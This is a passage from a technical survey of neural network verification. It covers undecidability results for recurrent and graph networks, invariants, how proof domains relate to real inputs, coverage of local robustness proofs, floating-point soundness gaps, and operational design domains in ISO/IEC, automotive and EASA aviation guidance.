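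### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads a text one symbol at a time and updates a fixed-length list of numbers, its *hidden state*, at each step. This list can store a text of any length if the numbers are exact. Suppose the hidden state is a single number h that starts at 0 and becomes 3h + 1 when the network reads "a" and 3h + 2 when it reads "b". Then "ab" gives 5 and "abb" gives 17. Every text gives a different number, so the whole text can be recovered from h.

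Chen, Gilroy and colleagues (2017), in *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers*, studied networks of this kind with one ReLU layer and exact fractions as weights. Each network assigns a probability to every string by predicting one symbol after another. Chen and colleagues proved several questions about them undecidable:

- Do the probabilities of all finite strings add up to 1?
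- Do two networks assign the same probability to every string?
- Which string has the highest probability?

The question of whether two networks behave the same on every string is closely related to robustness, though not directly about it. Anyone who compresses a network to fit on a phone would like to know that the compressed version always behaves like the original.

The probabilities of all finite strings can sum to less than 1 because a network may keep predicting symbols and never end the string. In one construction, finite strings receive less than 15% of the probability if a particular signal never appears in the network's computation.

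If we know that the probabilities add up to 1, finding the most probable string is decidable, but no computable formula gives a length by which that string must appear. If we limit the length to a polynomial in the size of the problem, the question is NP-complete, and even good approximations are hard to find. A network's behaviour can also change abruptly with length. One of Chen and colleagues' sample networks counts symbols and gives nearly all the probability to the string of exactly 100 "a"s, so we can learn little about its behaviour at that length by testing shorter strings.

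Fixed precision removes the undecidability here as well. Bergsträßer and colleagues note that a hidden state of D numbers with k bits each has only 2^(kD) possible values, which is 64 for two numbers of three bits. If such a network accepts a text of 64 or more symbols, it must pass through some hidden state twice, and we can delete the symbols read between the two visits without changing the result. So if the network accepts any text, it accepts one of at most 63 symbols. For 100 numbers of 32 bits, the limit is about 2 × 10⁹⁶³ symbols.

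### Graphs of any size

A graph consists of nodes and the edges that connect them, such as accounts in a social network and the friendships between them. Each node has a label, which is a list of numbers. In each layer, a typical graph neural network calculates a new label for every node from the node's old label and the sum of its neighbours' labels. A *node classifier* then classifies a node from its final label, while a *graph classifier* classifies the whole graph from the sum of all nodes' final labels.

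*Fundamental Limits in Formal Verification of Message-Passing Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) shows that this difference can determine whether verification is possible. No sound and complete verification algorithm exists for graph classifiers if graphs can be any size, each node can have up to four neighbours and labels can contain any positive whole number.

The proof starts from a puzzle by Emil Post. We get a list of pairs of strings, such as (aab, aa), (b, abb) and (ba, bb), and may use each pair as often as we like. The task is to put pairs in an order that makes the joined first strings equal the joined second strings. Here, the order 1, 3, 1, 2 works, because both sides then read "aabbaaabb". No algorithm can tell for every list of pairs whether a solution exists.

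Sälzer and Lange represent a solution as a graph in which one chain of nodes encodes the first string and another encodes the second. Additional nodes and edges mark where each pair begins. The classifier checks each node's neighbourhood, then sums over all nodes to detect whether any check failed. It outputs 0 if the graph represents a valid solution. The classifier needs only one layer before the final sum, so restricting verification to shallow networks would not help.

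Most research on the robustness of graph classifiers avoids this problem because it starts from a given graph and permits a limited number of changes, which also limits the size of the altered graphs.

For a node classifier, we don't need to limit the size. Suppose that the network has two layers and each node has at most three neighbours, so that the *degree* of the graph is at most 3. Information travels one edge per layer, so only nodes within two edges of the classified node can affect its output. There is the node itself, up to three neighbours and up to two further neighbours for each of those, which makes at most

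> 1 + 3 + 3 × 2 = 10 nodes.

The rest of the graph could contain a million more nodes or none, and the output would be the same.

The edges between the ten nodes may also form loops. Sälzer and Lange prove that for every such graph there is a tree, which is a connected graph without loops, that produces the same output. For example, if two neighbours of the classified node are connected to each other, the tree contains extra copies of them. Since each tree is itself a graph within the degree limit, it's enough to check trees.

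With degree 3 and two layers, there are only 20 tree shapes. For a fixed shape, the node classifier becomes an ordinary ReLU network whose inputs are the node labels. If each label has five numbers, the largest of these networks has 50 inputs. The verifier searches each network for a counterexample by solving linear programs, which works even if the labels have infinite ranges. If it finds none, the specification holds for graphs of any size.

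The domain in this example has infinitely many members and no limit on their size, but the limit on node degree makes it tractable. The difficulty depends on that limit and the number of layers. With a maximum degree of 100 and two layers, up to 10,001 nodes can affect the output, and with a maximum degree of 3 and ten layers, up to 3,070 can. A specification that restricts the labels of more distant nodes also requires deeper trees. The degree limit is easy to justify in chemistry, where a carbon atom, for example, has at most four neighbours. It is harder to justify in a social network, because someone could always have more friends than the limit allows.

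The result for node classifiers also depends on what else the specification can express. If it can require some node to be connected to every other node, that node can serve the same purpose as the final sum in a graph classifier. Sälzer and Lange point out that verification is then impossible again.

Graph neural networks that use fixed-precision numbers can be verified without a limit on node degree. *Verifying Quantized Graph Neural Networks is PSPACE-complete* (Sälzer, Schwarzentruber and Troquard, 2025) considers node classifiers, such as one that identifies bots in a social network. A user might require every account that sends at least 100 messages a minute to get a score of at least 0.6, whatever the accounts around it do. The paper's small example network meets this requirement because it divides the number of messages by 125, and 100/125 is 0.8. If the required score is 0.9, the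 paper's method constructs a counterexample, an account that sends 100 messages a minute and has four friends who send 250 each.

PSPACE, the complexity class in the title, contains the questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, though possibly in exponential time. The method needs little memory because it explores the tree around a node one branch at a time and discards each branch from memory before starting the next. The question is PSPACE-complete whether or not the degree has a limit. If both the degree and the number of layers have small fixed limits, finding a counterexample is in NP.

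Adding a sum over all nodes to each layer makes the question harder. In *Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable*, Chernobrovkin, Sälzer and colleagues (2025) prove that finding a counterexample for such networks is NEXPTIME-complete. If the specification limits the number of nodes, the problem becomes NP-complete. They also found that networks with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers were almost as accurate as the originals, so the assumption of low precision is realistic.

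### Proofs without a general method

An undecidability result rules out a single algorithm that works for every network in a class, but it may still be possible to prove a specification for one particular network. The transformer paper by Sälzer and colleagues explicitly leaves room for incomplete verifiers and notes that existing verification methods for transformers are already incomplete. Some networks are also easier to analyse, such as a classifier that truncates every text to a fixed length.

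Individual networks can sometimes be verified even when the general problem has high complexity. Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete in general, but Katz and colleagues proved properties of the ACAS Xu networks.

For recurrent networks, one way to cover every length is to find an *invariant*, a set of hidden states that the network can never leave. Suppose a network has one hidden number h, which starts at 0. After each input x between −1 and 1, it becomes

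> max(0, h/2 + x).

The interval from 0 to 2 is an invariant. It contains the starting value, and if h is at most 2, the next value is at most 2/2 + 1 = 2, so h never exceeds 2, no matter how many inputs there are.

Checking one length at a time can't give this guarantee. Suppose the specification requires h to stay at or below 1.9. If every input is 1, h takes the values 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and 1.9375. The specification holds for every sequence of up to four inputs, but a sequence of five 1s violates it.

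An invariant doesn't always exist. If the network above added x to h without halving h first, a long series of 1s would push h past any limit. For the undecidable classes of network, some true specifications have no invariant that a program could recognise. If every true specification had one, a verifier could always decide whether a specification holds by alternating between testing longer and longer texts and trying more and more candidate invariants, because one of the two searches would eventually succeed.

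## What a verification result says, and about which inputs

A verification result applies to the domain that the verifier received, whether it consists of images, texts or graphs. To use the result for another set of inputs, we need to know how that set is related to the domain.

### Smaller, larger and empty domains

Albarghouthi's toy network, f(x) = max(0, 2x + 1), has an output of at most 3 for every x from −1 to 1. A proof of this also covers every subset of that interval, such as −0.5 to 0.5. It implies nothing about inputs outside −1 to 1. The output exceeds 3 at x = 1.01, where it is 3.02, but not at x = −2, where it is 0.

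A counterexample refutes a claim for every domain that contains it. The input x = 1.5 gives an output of 4, so it refutes the claim for the whole real line but not for the domain from −1 to 1. Enlarging a domain can therefore make a true specification false by adding a counterexample, but it can't make a false specification true, because the existing counterexamples remain in the domain.

An empty domain contains no counterexamples, so every specification about it is true. Suppose an engineer swaps the limits on distance in property 3 of the ACAS Xu networks, so that the intruder must be at least 1,800 and at most 1,500 feet away. A verifier can then prove both that "clear of conflict" never has the lowest score and that it always does. Both proofs are correct but worthless, because no input meets both limits. Contradictory limits are easy to overlook in a file with thousands of lines, but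 the engineer can test for them by replacing the output condition with an impossible one, such as 1 < 0. If the verifier still returns a proof, the domain is empty.

This test would not catch the scaling mistake described earlier, where the domain contained plenty of numbers but all of them stood for negative distances. The engineer can catch that mistake by checking that a few real encounters that should be in the domain are in it.

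### Splitting a domain that the verifier can't decide

An inconclusive result implies nothing about smaller or larger domains, and an approximation that is too coarse for D may still be good enough for parts of D. *Branch and bound* therefore splits a domain that the verifier can't decide into two parts and tries each one. If the verifier proves both parts, the proof covers the whole domain. It can split by the two modes of a single ReLU unit, which usually makes the approximation tighter because the unit is linear in each mode. Repeated splitting produces a tree of smaller and smaller domains.

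In *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study where along each branch of this tree the parts become small enough for the verifier to prove. They call these points the verdict boundary, and its position is measured by the number of splits along each branch, not by distance from an input.

If a claim is true on D, it is true on every part of D, but the verifier's estimate of how safely the claim holds can still get worse after a split. This can happen with α,β-CROWN, which calculates a new approximation for each part. Ren and colleagues measured how often this happened for five image classifiers. The estimate never fell along 97% to 99% of the branches for four of them and 72% for the fifth, although most of the fifth's drops were isolated.

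Because the estimate is so regular, a verifier can skip some proof attempts. Suppose a part first becomes provable after 11 splits. Checking after every split takes 11 attempts, while checking after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 splits, and then after 12, 10 and 11 to narrow the range, takes 8. On 500 verification problems, methods of this kind reduced the average time by 17% to 30%.

### Domains that are too wide or too narrow

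Let R be the set of inputs that occur in use. How far a result on D helps the user depends on how D and R overlap:

| Relation between D and R | A proof on D | A counterexample in D |
|---|---|---|
| D contains R and other inputs | Covers every real input | May never occur |
| D contains only part of R | Leaves real inputs unproved | Can occur |
| D contains part of R and other inputs | Leaves real inputs unproved | May never occur |
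| D equals R | Covers every real input | Can occur |

A norm ball around a photograph belongs in the third row because it includes noise that no camera produces and leaves out almost every other photograph.

Toledo, Shriver and colleagues (2021) measured what happens when a domain is too wide in *Distribution Models for Falsification and Verification of DNNs*. They used a classifier of small clothing images and 20 properties it should satisfy. One property requires that if the network classifies an image as a sneaker, it ranks "sandal" above "shirt". In the appendix, they state this property for every x in [0, 1]ⁿ, so the domain contains every possible arrangement of pixel intensities.

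To narrow the input domain, Toledo and colleagues trained a *variational autoencoder*, a pair of networks that learns to compress pictures into a few numbers and to reconstruct them. They put the reconstructing half in front of the classifier. For their main test, this half had only two inputs, each from −3 to 3, so the domain shrank to the pictures it could produce from those two numbers. They ran three verifiers and four programs that search for counterexamples on both the original and the narrower domain.

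Most counterexamples on the original domain looked like noise, while many on the narrower one were recognisable boots, trousers or sandals. A separate, larger autoencoder measured how much each counterexample resembled the training pictures. The median similarity was below 0.1 without the generator and above 0.6 with it. This measure probably favours generated pictures, because they tended to score higher than real test pictures, but the noise scored far below both.

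The number of counterexamples also fell on the narrower domain. One search method found 71 there, compared with 85 on the original domain. The verifier nnenum proved the property in 25 problems on the narrower domain and in none on the original, where Toledo and colleagues had expected the properties to fail. For one property, the tools found counterexamples only when the inputs came from the generator. Every image the generator produces is also in the original domain, so the property was false there too, but the tools had missed the counterexamples when searching the larger space.

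Toledo and colleagues repeated the search on DroNet, a network that steers a drone using images of 200 by 200 pixels. Each of the ten properties limits how sharply the drone may turn when the estimated collision risk is in a certain range. The search found violations of all ten on the original domain, of six when the generator was an autoencoder, and of two when it was a generative adversarial network. The last two figures differ because each generator defines its own domain. The remaining properties may still be violated, because this search method can't prove that a property holds.

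A generator that produces only realistic images is useful for finding counterexamples, but a proof needs a generator that can produce every image that can occur, including rare ones. Toledo and colleagues note that autoencoders are usually thought to cover more of the variety in the data but produce blurred images, while generative adversarial networks produce sharper images but miss more of that variety. An engineer might therefore choose one generator for finding faults and another for proving their absence.

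The limits on the generator's inputs also affect which pictures a result covers. Each of an autoencoder's inputs usually follows a bell curve around 0, and a range from −3 to 3 covers 99.7% of it. With two inputs, 99.5% of all combinations lie within the limits, but with 512 inputs only about 25% do. An autoencoder also doesn't guarantee that typical pictures correspond to values near 0. *VeriFlow* (2024) instead uses a *flow model*, a type of generator that also gives the probability density of each picture it generates. It verifies a digit classifier on likely pictures and also examines very unlikely ones, where the sensible condition is that the classifier should not be too confident. A different domain may therefore require a different output condition.

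Any domain defined by a generator depends on how well the generator represents the inputs that will occur, which is a statistical question. Testing methods use generators in a similar way. According to *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023), these methods find more meaningful faults but can't give a deterministic guarantee.

### Why local proofs don't add up to a global one

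Suppose a developer has proofs for 10,000 boxes of radius 0.1 around images of 28 by 28 pixels, with intensities from 0 to 1. Each box is at most 0.2 wide in each of 784 dimensions, so its volume is at most

> 0.2⁷⁸⁴ ≈ 10⁻⁵⁴⁸.

Even if no two boxes overlap, together they fill at most about 10⁻⁵⁴⁴ of the unit cube of all possible images. A box four times as wide, spanning 80% of every pixel's range, would fill only about 10⁻⁷⁶ of the cube.

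Volume is a poor measure of what the proofs are worth, so these figures are less damaging than they look. Nearly all of the cube consists of images that look like static. The set of all possible 8-bit images has a volume of exactly zero, because it is a finite set of points. A region with no volume can therefore contain every image the network will ever receive, so a region that fills almost the entire cube can contain none of them.

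What matters more is the share of expected inputs that the proofs cover:

> coverage = the probability that a new input lies in at least one of the proved domains.

We can estimate coverage by collecting new images and counting how many lie in a box. If none of 10,000 independent images do, we can be 95% confident that the coverage is below 0.03%.

*Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) reports 0% coverage by local proofs for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The largest radius used for MNIST in the 2021 verification competition was 0.05. The two most similar images of each digit were farther apart than that, so a proof around one image never covered another image of the same digit.

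Larger boxes would not necessarily help. Geng and colleagues show a training image of a 1 that the network classifies as an 8 after a change of 0.2. It is the closest training image to a test image that is also a 1, but the two are more than 0.2 apart. A ball around the training image that is large enough to include the test image also includes the counterexample, so the specification is false and no verifier can prove it.

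A network proven robust on the entire cube would be useless, because it would give every image the same label. Suppose its label never changed within an L∞ distance of 0.1 of any image in the cube. Any two images are at most 1 apart, so we could turn any image into any other, such as a 3 into an 8, in ten steps of at most 0.1 each, and the label would not change at any step. A useful classifier must therefore have images near which its label changes. We can only ask that these are not images that matter, which again requires a definition of the valid inputs.

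Local proofs provide statistical evidence about new inputs. For example, Ladner and colleagues reported a certified accuracy of 66.04% at ε = 2/255 for one network. If the test images are a random sample of what the network will receive, there is about a 66% chance that the network will label the next photograph correctly and that the verifier will prove the label constant throughout the ball around it. Finding out whether the proof succeeds requires running the verifier on that photograph.

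### Activation patterns as domains

Geng and colleagues propose to define domains by what happens inside the network instead of by distance. A ReLU unit is active if its weighted sum is positive and inactive otherwise. Images of the same digit tend to activate many of the same units, even if their pixels differ a lot. To obtain a pattern for the digit 1, a program runs the network on all training images of a 1 and counts how often each unit is active. For a chosen share δ, such as 0.99, the pattern requires that

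- every unit that was active for at least 99% of these images is active, and
- every unit that was active for at most 1% of them is inactive.

Other units may be in either state. The domain is the set of all inputs that follow the pattern. Lowering δ adds units to the pattern, which makes the domain smaller.

The table totals the counts that Geng and colleagues give for the 10,000 test images. The last column counts cases in which an image follows the pattern of a digit other than its own.

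| δ | Images of a 1 that follow the pattern for 1 (of 1,135) | Images of any digit that follow their own pattern | Cases of a wrong pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1,124 | 9,749 | 208 |
| 0.99 | 959 | 7,815 | 24 |
| 0.95 | 456 | 2,924 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 126 | 778 | 0 |

With δ = 0.99, the verifier Marabou proved that the network labels every input that follows the pattern for 1 as a 1, however far it is from any training image. This domain contains 959 of the 1,135 test images of a 1, or 84%. The paper's abstract gives 84% as the figure for MNIST, but over all ten digits, 78% of images follow the pattern for their own digit. Geng and colleagues also proved that no input can follow the patterns of two digits at once with δ = 0.99. With δ = 1.00, they could construct an input that follows both patterns for any pair of digits.

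They also combined patterns with norm balls, using seven MNIST images with known counterexamples from the 2021 competition. They kept only the inputs in each ball that follow the pattern for the image's label. With δ = 0.99, the network was robust on the remaining inputs around all seven images at a radius of 0.05, and around six at a radius of 0.3. For colour photographs, three of seven examples passed at a radius of 0.12 with δ = 0.90, though this test considered only one wrong label for each image.

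These proofs don't make the network safer against the original counterexamples. The pattern excludes those inputs from the domain, but an attacker can still use them. However, a program can check whether an input follows the pattern by running the network once, so a user can at least tell whether the proof applies to that input.

Geng and colleagues suggest that the pattern for 1 could serve "to some extent" as a machine-checkable definition of the digit, but that claim needs more support. The proof shows that the network labels every input in the domain as a 1, not that a person would. A pattern is also specific to one network and changes with retraining, whereas a range in feet or a ball around an image stays the same.

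### The largest domain on which a condition holds

One open-ended stability question in ISO/IEC is "what is the largest stable domain?" Taken literally, the answer is trivially the set of all inputs that satisfy the condition, which doesn't help an engineer identify those inputs. To get a useful answer, we have to fix the shape of the domain and look for the largest one of that shape.

Bosman, Berger and colleagues, in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, use binary search to estimate the *critical ε*, the largest radius at which a network can be proved robust in a ball around a given input. If the verifier proves robustness at 0.1 and finds a counterexample at 0.2, the critical value lies between them, and the next attempt is at 0.15. This works because a proof also covers every smaller ball, and a counterexample rules out robustness in every larger one. Some attempts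 can take hours, so Bosman and colleagues try several radii at the same time and stop those that have become unnecessary, such as an attempt at 0.1 once there is a proof at 0.2.

Bosman and colleagues argue that the share of images with a proof at one radius hides differences between networks. Suppose two networks both have proofs for 80% of images at a radius of 0.02. The first may fail on most of those images at 0.021, while the second remains robust up to 0.1. The full distribution of critical values would show this difference. For 11 of 12 widely used MNIST networks, the distribution was consistent with a log-normal curve, in which the logarithms of the values form a bell curve. Bosman and colleagues found no significant difference between training and test images for any of the 12, which supports using such statistics to predict robustness around new images of the same kind.

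*LEVIS*, by Chehade, Li and colleagues (2024), finds the radius of the ball by looking for the nearest input that breaks the condition, and it also moves the ball's centre. Suppose the condition holds between −2 and 6 and the search starts at 0. The nearest violation is at −2, so the radius is 2. The nearest violation in the opposite direction is at 6, so the method moves the centre to the midpoint, 2, and the radius becomes 4.

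In more dimensions, the method alternates between several directions and ends with a ball that touches the boundary at two or more points. That ball isn't necessarily the largest. In a region shaped like a corridor leading to a wide room, for example, the search could end with a ball that touches both walls of the corridor. A second version of LEVIS therefore collects many balls to cover more of the region.

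Chehade and colleagues tested a small network that predicts power flows in an electricity grid from three inputs. The largest L∞ ball around one point had a radius of 16.24, compared with 4.52 for a simpler method that limits how fast the output can change. For MNIST, most balls had a radius below 0.07.

If this kind of search misses the nearest violation and finds one farther away, the ball will be too large and will contain a counterexample. Such an error is more dangerous than an inconclusive result. The faster solver in LEVIS is guaranteed to find the nearest violation only under certain conditions, although its results in tests were close to optimal. A sound verifier should therefore check the ball before anyone relies on it.

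### What share of a domain breaks the condition

If we can't prove that the condition holds throughout D, we can estimate the share of D that violates it. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that decides, with a chosen level of confidence, whether this share is below a chosen threshold. The method only needs to run the network on sampled inputs, so it doesn't depend on the network's internal structure. The evaluation covers 38 networks, including five large image classifiers such as ResNet50 and VGG19.

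By the same calculation as for random prompts, about 3,000 independent draws without a violation give 95% confidence that the share of violating inputs is below 0.1%.

Unlike a proof, this guarantee doesn't carry over to subsets of D. If 0.1% of D breaks the condition, a subset of that size could consist entirely of violations. As with prompts, the share of violations also depends on how the inputs are drawn. Suppose a classifier fails only when 20 particular pixels are all in the upper half of their permitted range. If every value is equally likely and the pixels vary independently, this happens about once in a million draws, but brighter light in the room could make it happen with every image.

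### From real numbers to a running program

Most proofs assume that the network computes with real numbers and ignore the rounding in a running program. With 32-bit floating-point numbers, a program that calculates 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right gets 0, because the format can't represent 2²⁴ + 1 and the program rounds it to 2²⁴. With 64-bit floating-point numbers, it gets 1. The 32-bit program also gets 1 if it subtracts before adding the 1. Cordeiro and colleagues call the difference between the mathematical network and the running one the *implementation gap*.

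Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that exploit this gap. They took an MNIST classifier trained to resist changes of up to 0.1 per pixel and added a unit that calculates a sum like the one above. The sum's value depends on how the computer does its arithmetic, and it can switch the network to wrong answers. One of their networks had an accuracy of 98.11% with 64-bit numbers and 0.11% with 32-bit numbers, and another had the reverse.

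The outputs of three other networks depend on the order in which the computer adds numbers. That order can vary with the hardware, the software library and the number of images the program processes at once. With PyTorch on a graphics processor, one network had an accuracy of 0.11% when it received images one at a time and 98.11% when it received ten at a time.

Szász and colleagues then tested eight verifiers in ten configurations on the first 100 MNIST test images. A configuration passed if it certified none of the images as robust.

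| What triggers the wrong answers | Configurations that passed |
|---|---|
| Precision | 0 of 10 |
| Order of addition, easiest to detect | 10 of 10 |
| Order of addition, harder to detect | 4 of 10 |
| Order of addition, hardest to detect | 0 of 10 |

They attribute the four passes in the third row to luck, since they also prove that such methods can't guarantee a correct result when the order of operations is unknown. The hardest trigger didn't go off in any of the eight environments they tried, but they argue that a verifier should still find it, because listing all the orders a complex system might use is very hard.

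Somebody has to plant these triggers, so the experiments don't show how often rounding invalidates proofs about ordinary networks. But the problem can also occur without sabotage. Szász and colleagues cite 2025 research in which changing the order of operations was enough to produce inputs that a network misclassified.

A margin in the proof can allow for rounding error. Suppose the right label leads by at least 0.01 everywhere in D and rounding can change each score by at most 0.004. The running program then gives the same label throughout D. The limit on rounding is hard to establish, and it has to hold for every order of operations and precision that the program might use. Szász and colleagues point out that a verifier can be sound for a running program if the order of operations is fixed and the verifier follows the same order, precision and rounding rules, though they don't offer a finished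 solution. A complete specification would therefore name the computing environment as well as the inputs.

### Comparing two networks

ISO/IEC's rule that a comparison must use the same task, domain and objective is easy to break by accident. Some researchers calculate the share of robust images among only those that a network labels correctly, which can give each network a different set of images. Suppose that out of 10,000 test images, network A labels 9,900 correctly and is proven robust on 6,000 of them, while network B labels 7,000 correctly and is proven robust on 5,600 of them. B has the higher share among correctly labelled images (80% against 61%), but A has the higher share on the full set (60% against 56%), which is the only comparison that uses the same domains for both networks.

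Activation patterns cause a similar problem, because each network has its own. If one network correctly labels every input that follows its pattern and another doesn't, the reason may be that the first network's domain is smaller. A fair comparison would count how many images from a common set each network's proofs cover.

Even a comparison that follows the rule can turn out differently on another domain. A verifier may prove one network robust on 90% of images and another on 80% at a radius of 0.01, but on 20% and 60% at a radius of 0.05. Neither network is more robust in general, so a report of the comparison should state the radius.

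The proof about handwritten 1s shows how much detail a full statement requires. In short form, it is that the network is robust for 84% of the images. Written out, the result is:

> This network, calculated with real numbers, gives "1" a higher score than any other digit for every input that activates all the units that were active for at least 99% of the training images of a 1 and none of the units that were active for at most 1% of them.

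The domain contains 959 of the 1,135 test images of the digit 1. The proof does not cover the other 176, even if the network labels them correctly.

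## Matching the specified domain to the conditions of use

A robustness proof for handwritten 1s helps a bank only if the digits on its cheques lie in the domain the proof covers. ISO/IEC recommends, but doesn't require, that the domain be sufficient for the task. This leaves the developer to find out which inputs will occur in use and describe them by attributes.

ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3 (ISO/IEC, 2025), a December 2025 draft of the standard's third part, which covers statistical methods, gives guidance on this. Voting on the draft closed on 28 April 2026, according to the Serbian standards institute's entry for the project, and ISO/IEC's catalogue lists it as still under development.

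### From an environment to attributes

The top-down route, one of two in the draft, starts with the intended use and breaks it into conditions that could affect the input. For a self-driving car, ISO/IEC divides the environment into weather, lighting and road conditions. An engineer can narrow weather to rain, and then rain to drops on the lens and reflections on the road. Each of these is a perturbation, meaning a change in the input that the network should withstand. The draft recommends formally describing the kind of perturbation, its variability and its intensity, and justifying the description.

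The bottom-up route starts with perturbations observed in real data, such as failure reports. Suppose several cars fail to detect the lane markings when a low sun shines along a wet road. The original list had "sun" and "rain" as separate conditions, so it had no entry for this one. The engineer can add sun height and road wetness as attributes and test them together.

ISO/IEC recommends the top-down route when a project begins and expects developers to correct the domain from the bottom up as they build the system. The top-down route omits conditions nobody thought of, and the bottom-up route covers only failures that have happened and been recorded. Recorded failures also don't show where a limit should be. If the three known failures all occurred with the sun below 8 degrees, the system might still start to fail at 15 degrees.

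Combinations of perturbations are a further problem because there are so many of them. Ten perturbations can form 45 pairs and 1,013 combinations of two or more. ISO/IEC requires organisations to test each perturbation separately, whenever possible, and to test "meaningful combinations", but it leaves them to decide which combinations are meaningful.

### In-domain and out-of-domain robustness

The draft defines a domain as a region of the theoretically possible inputs, set by meaningful criteria. This agrees with the definition in the published standard, but ISO/IEC now also considers what happens outside the region.

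*In-domain robustness* concerns unusual conditions within the intended domain. For a system that recognises German as spoken in Germany, these include distant voices, a poor microphone, a corrupted audio file and rare words, such as technical terms borrowed from English. Adversarial changes to an input also count as in-domain. *Out-of-domain robustness* concerns conditions beyond the intended domain, such as Austrian German, which has its own words and pronunciation. The organisation can test Austrian German alone, add Swiss German or try to cover every other form of German. Users can learn from the results what to expect if they use the system in Austria, although a good result doesn't mean that the makers designed it for use there.

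For a formal claim, only the set given to the verifier changes between examining the network inside its intended domain D and examining it outside D. To examine it outside, the engineer specifies a second domain and proves the condition on that. In both cases, someone has to define the boundary. This is hard for German and Austrian accents because they change gradually between Munich and Salzburg, and because location doesn't determine accent, since a Viennese tourist still speaks Austrian German in Berlin.

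ISO/IEC requires an organisation that assesses robustness statistically to define and document:

- the intended domain of use, including its relevant attributes;
- whether the assessment is in-domain or out-of-domain, with the unusual circumstances or the other domains that it considers;
- where the method needs it, the behaviour expected of the system under perturbation.

The organisation must also set a threshold before the test. For out-of-domain robustness, this can be a limit on how far performance may drop, which measures only stability. With a limit of 5 percentage points, a system that recognises 60% of German words and 59% of Austrian ones passes, while a system that recognises 97% and 90% fails, although the second is far better in both countries. A report of the drop should therefore include both percentages.

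### The same inputs in different proportions

In an example from ISO/IEC, men and women are equally common among the speakers in the intended domain, but 80% of the speakers in one place of use are men. The system's measured performance can differ there, even though every recording from that place belongs to the domain.

Suppose the system recognises 96% of words correctly for men and 90% for women. Its overall accuracy is 93% with equal numbers of men and women, 94.8% if 80% of speakers are men, and 91.2% if 80% are women. Limits on attributes can't specify the mix of speakers, because they determine only which recordings are possible. We also need a distribution over recordings, like the distribution of prompts in the statistical specifications for language models.

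A proof for every input in D holds for any mixture of speakers, but an average over D can change with the mixture, as can the share of inputs around which a verifier can prove robustness. If an organisation reports accuracy for men and women separately, users can calculate the average for their own mixture, as long as their speakers don't also differ from those tested in some other way, such as age.

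The ISO/IEC draft classifies such cases inconsistently. It presents the changed ratio as an example of out-of-domain robustness, but discusses "distribution-shift robustness" under in-domain assessment. The inconsistency arises because the draft uses "in-domain" and "out-of-domain" to describe both whether an input belongs to the set and how often it occurs.

A program can quickly detect a change in the ratio of men to women by checking many recordings together, but not by checking them one at a time, since a single male voice is normal. If men and women were equally common, fewer than one in a thousand samples of 30 independent speakers would include 24 or more men. ISO/IEC therefore requires organisations, at regular intervals, to collect data that represent actual use and retest the system on them, more often where the risk is higher. When they re-evaluate the system, they must document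 how the network and the domain have changed.

### Operational design domains on the road

An operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a system is designed to work. The term comes from automated driving, where ISO (2023) standardised its description in ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems — Specification for operational design domain*. The standard mainly concerns systems that drive themselves only under certain conditions. ISO describes the domain of a system that can drive anywhere as unlimited.

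ISO arranges the attributes in three groups. Scenery includes zones, junctions, lanes and the road surface. Environmental conditions include temperature, wind, rainfall, snowfall, airborne particles, light and data connections. The third group covers other traffic and the vehicle itself. The format allows inclusions, exclusions and conditional statements, and it calls for objective boundaries, such as "at most 10 mm of rain an hour" instead of the vague "not in heavy rain".

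If the conditions of use include a conditional statement, one box may not be enough to describe the domain. For example, a manufacturer might allow speeds up to 130 km/h on a dry road and up to 100 km/h in the rain. A single box, with one range for speed and one for rainfall, would either permit 130 km/h in the rain or forbid it on a dry road, so the domain needs two boxes, one for each condition.

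ISO distinguishes the design domain from the *target operational domain*, the conditions where the vehicle will drive, and the *current operational domain*, the conditions around it at a given moment. For example, a car designed for roads without snow might have the motorways around Munich as its target domain, and its current domain might include a snowstorm one morning.

In the standard, ISO first expects the target domain to be larger than the design domain in many cases, but two paragraphs later expects the design domain to be larger in general. The second expectation makes sense as a requirement on any system that should work everywhere in its target area, but the first is probably closer to practice. ISO also accepts that no practical description of a design domain will cover everything that can happen on the road. The vehicle therefore needs a fallback for when conditions leave the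 domain, such as a manoeuvre that brings it to a state of minimal risk. ISO also recommends testing outside the domain to make sure that nobody can misuse the system there.

### Parameters and distributions in aviation

Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023) contrast the scenario-based approach used in driving with a data-centred approach for aircraft. They propose dimensions along which engineers can explicitly state the parameters of an operational design domain.

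The main European guidance comes from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which published Issue 02 of its *Concept Paper: guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* in March 2024. A proposed Issue 03 adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and more advanced automation. EASA (2026) took comments on it until 12 August 2026, and EASA (2026) still called it a proposal in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities that September.

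Issue 02 separates two levels that ISO 34503 combines. The operational domain describes the conditions for the whole system, such as the weather in which an aircraft may fly. The operational design domain refines those conditions for the part of the system that contains the network and the programs that prepare its inputs and process its outputs. EASA makes this distinction because a description of the aircraft's conditions isn't detailed enough for selecting training data.

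EASA also allows the range of one parameter to depend on another. Air temperature shows why. In a standard atmosphere, the temperature is 15 °C at sea level and falls by about 2 degrees for every 1,000 feet up to 36,000 feet. Suppose an engineer allows a deviation of 30 degrees either way. With h for the altitude in thousands of feet and T for the temperature, the domain is

> 0 ≤ h ≤ 36 and −15 − 2h ≤ T ≤ 45 − 2h.

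If temperature T and altitude had separate ranges, T would have to span −87 to 45 °C at every altitude. The resulting box has more than twice the area of the domain defined by linear inequalities, and it includes air at 45 °C at 36,000 feet. A verifier that accepts linear inequalities can use the smaller domain directly.

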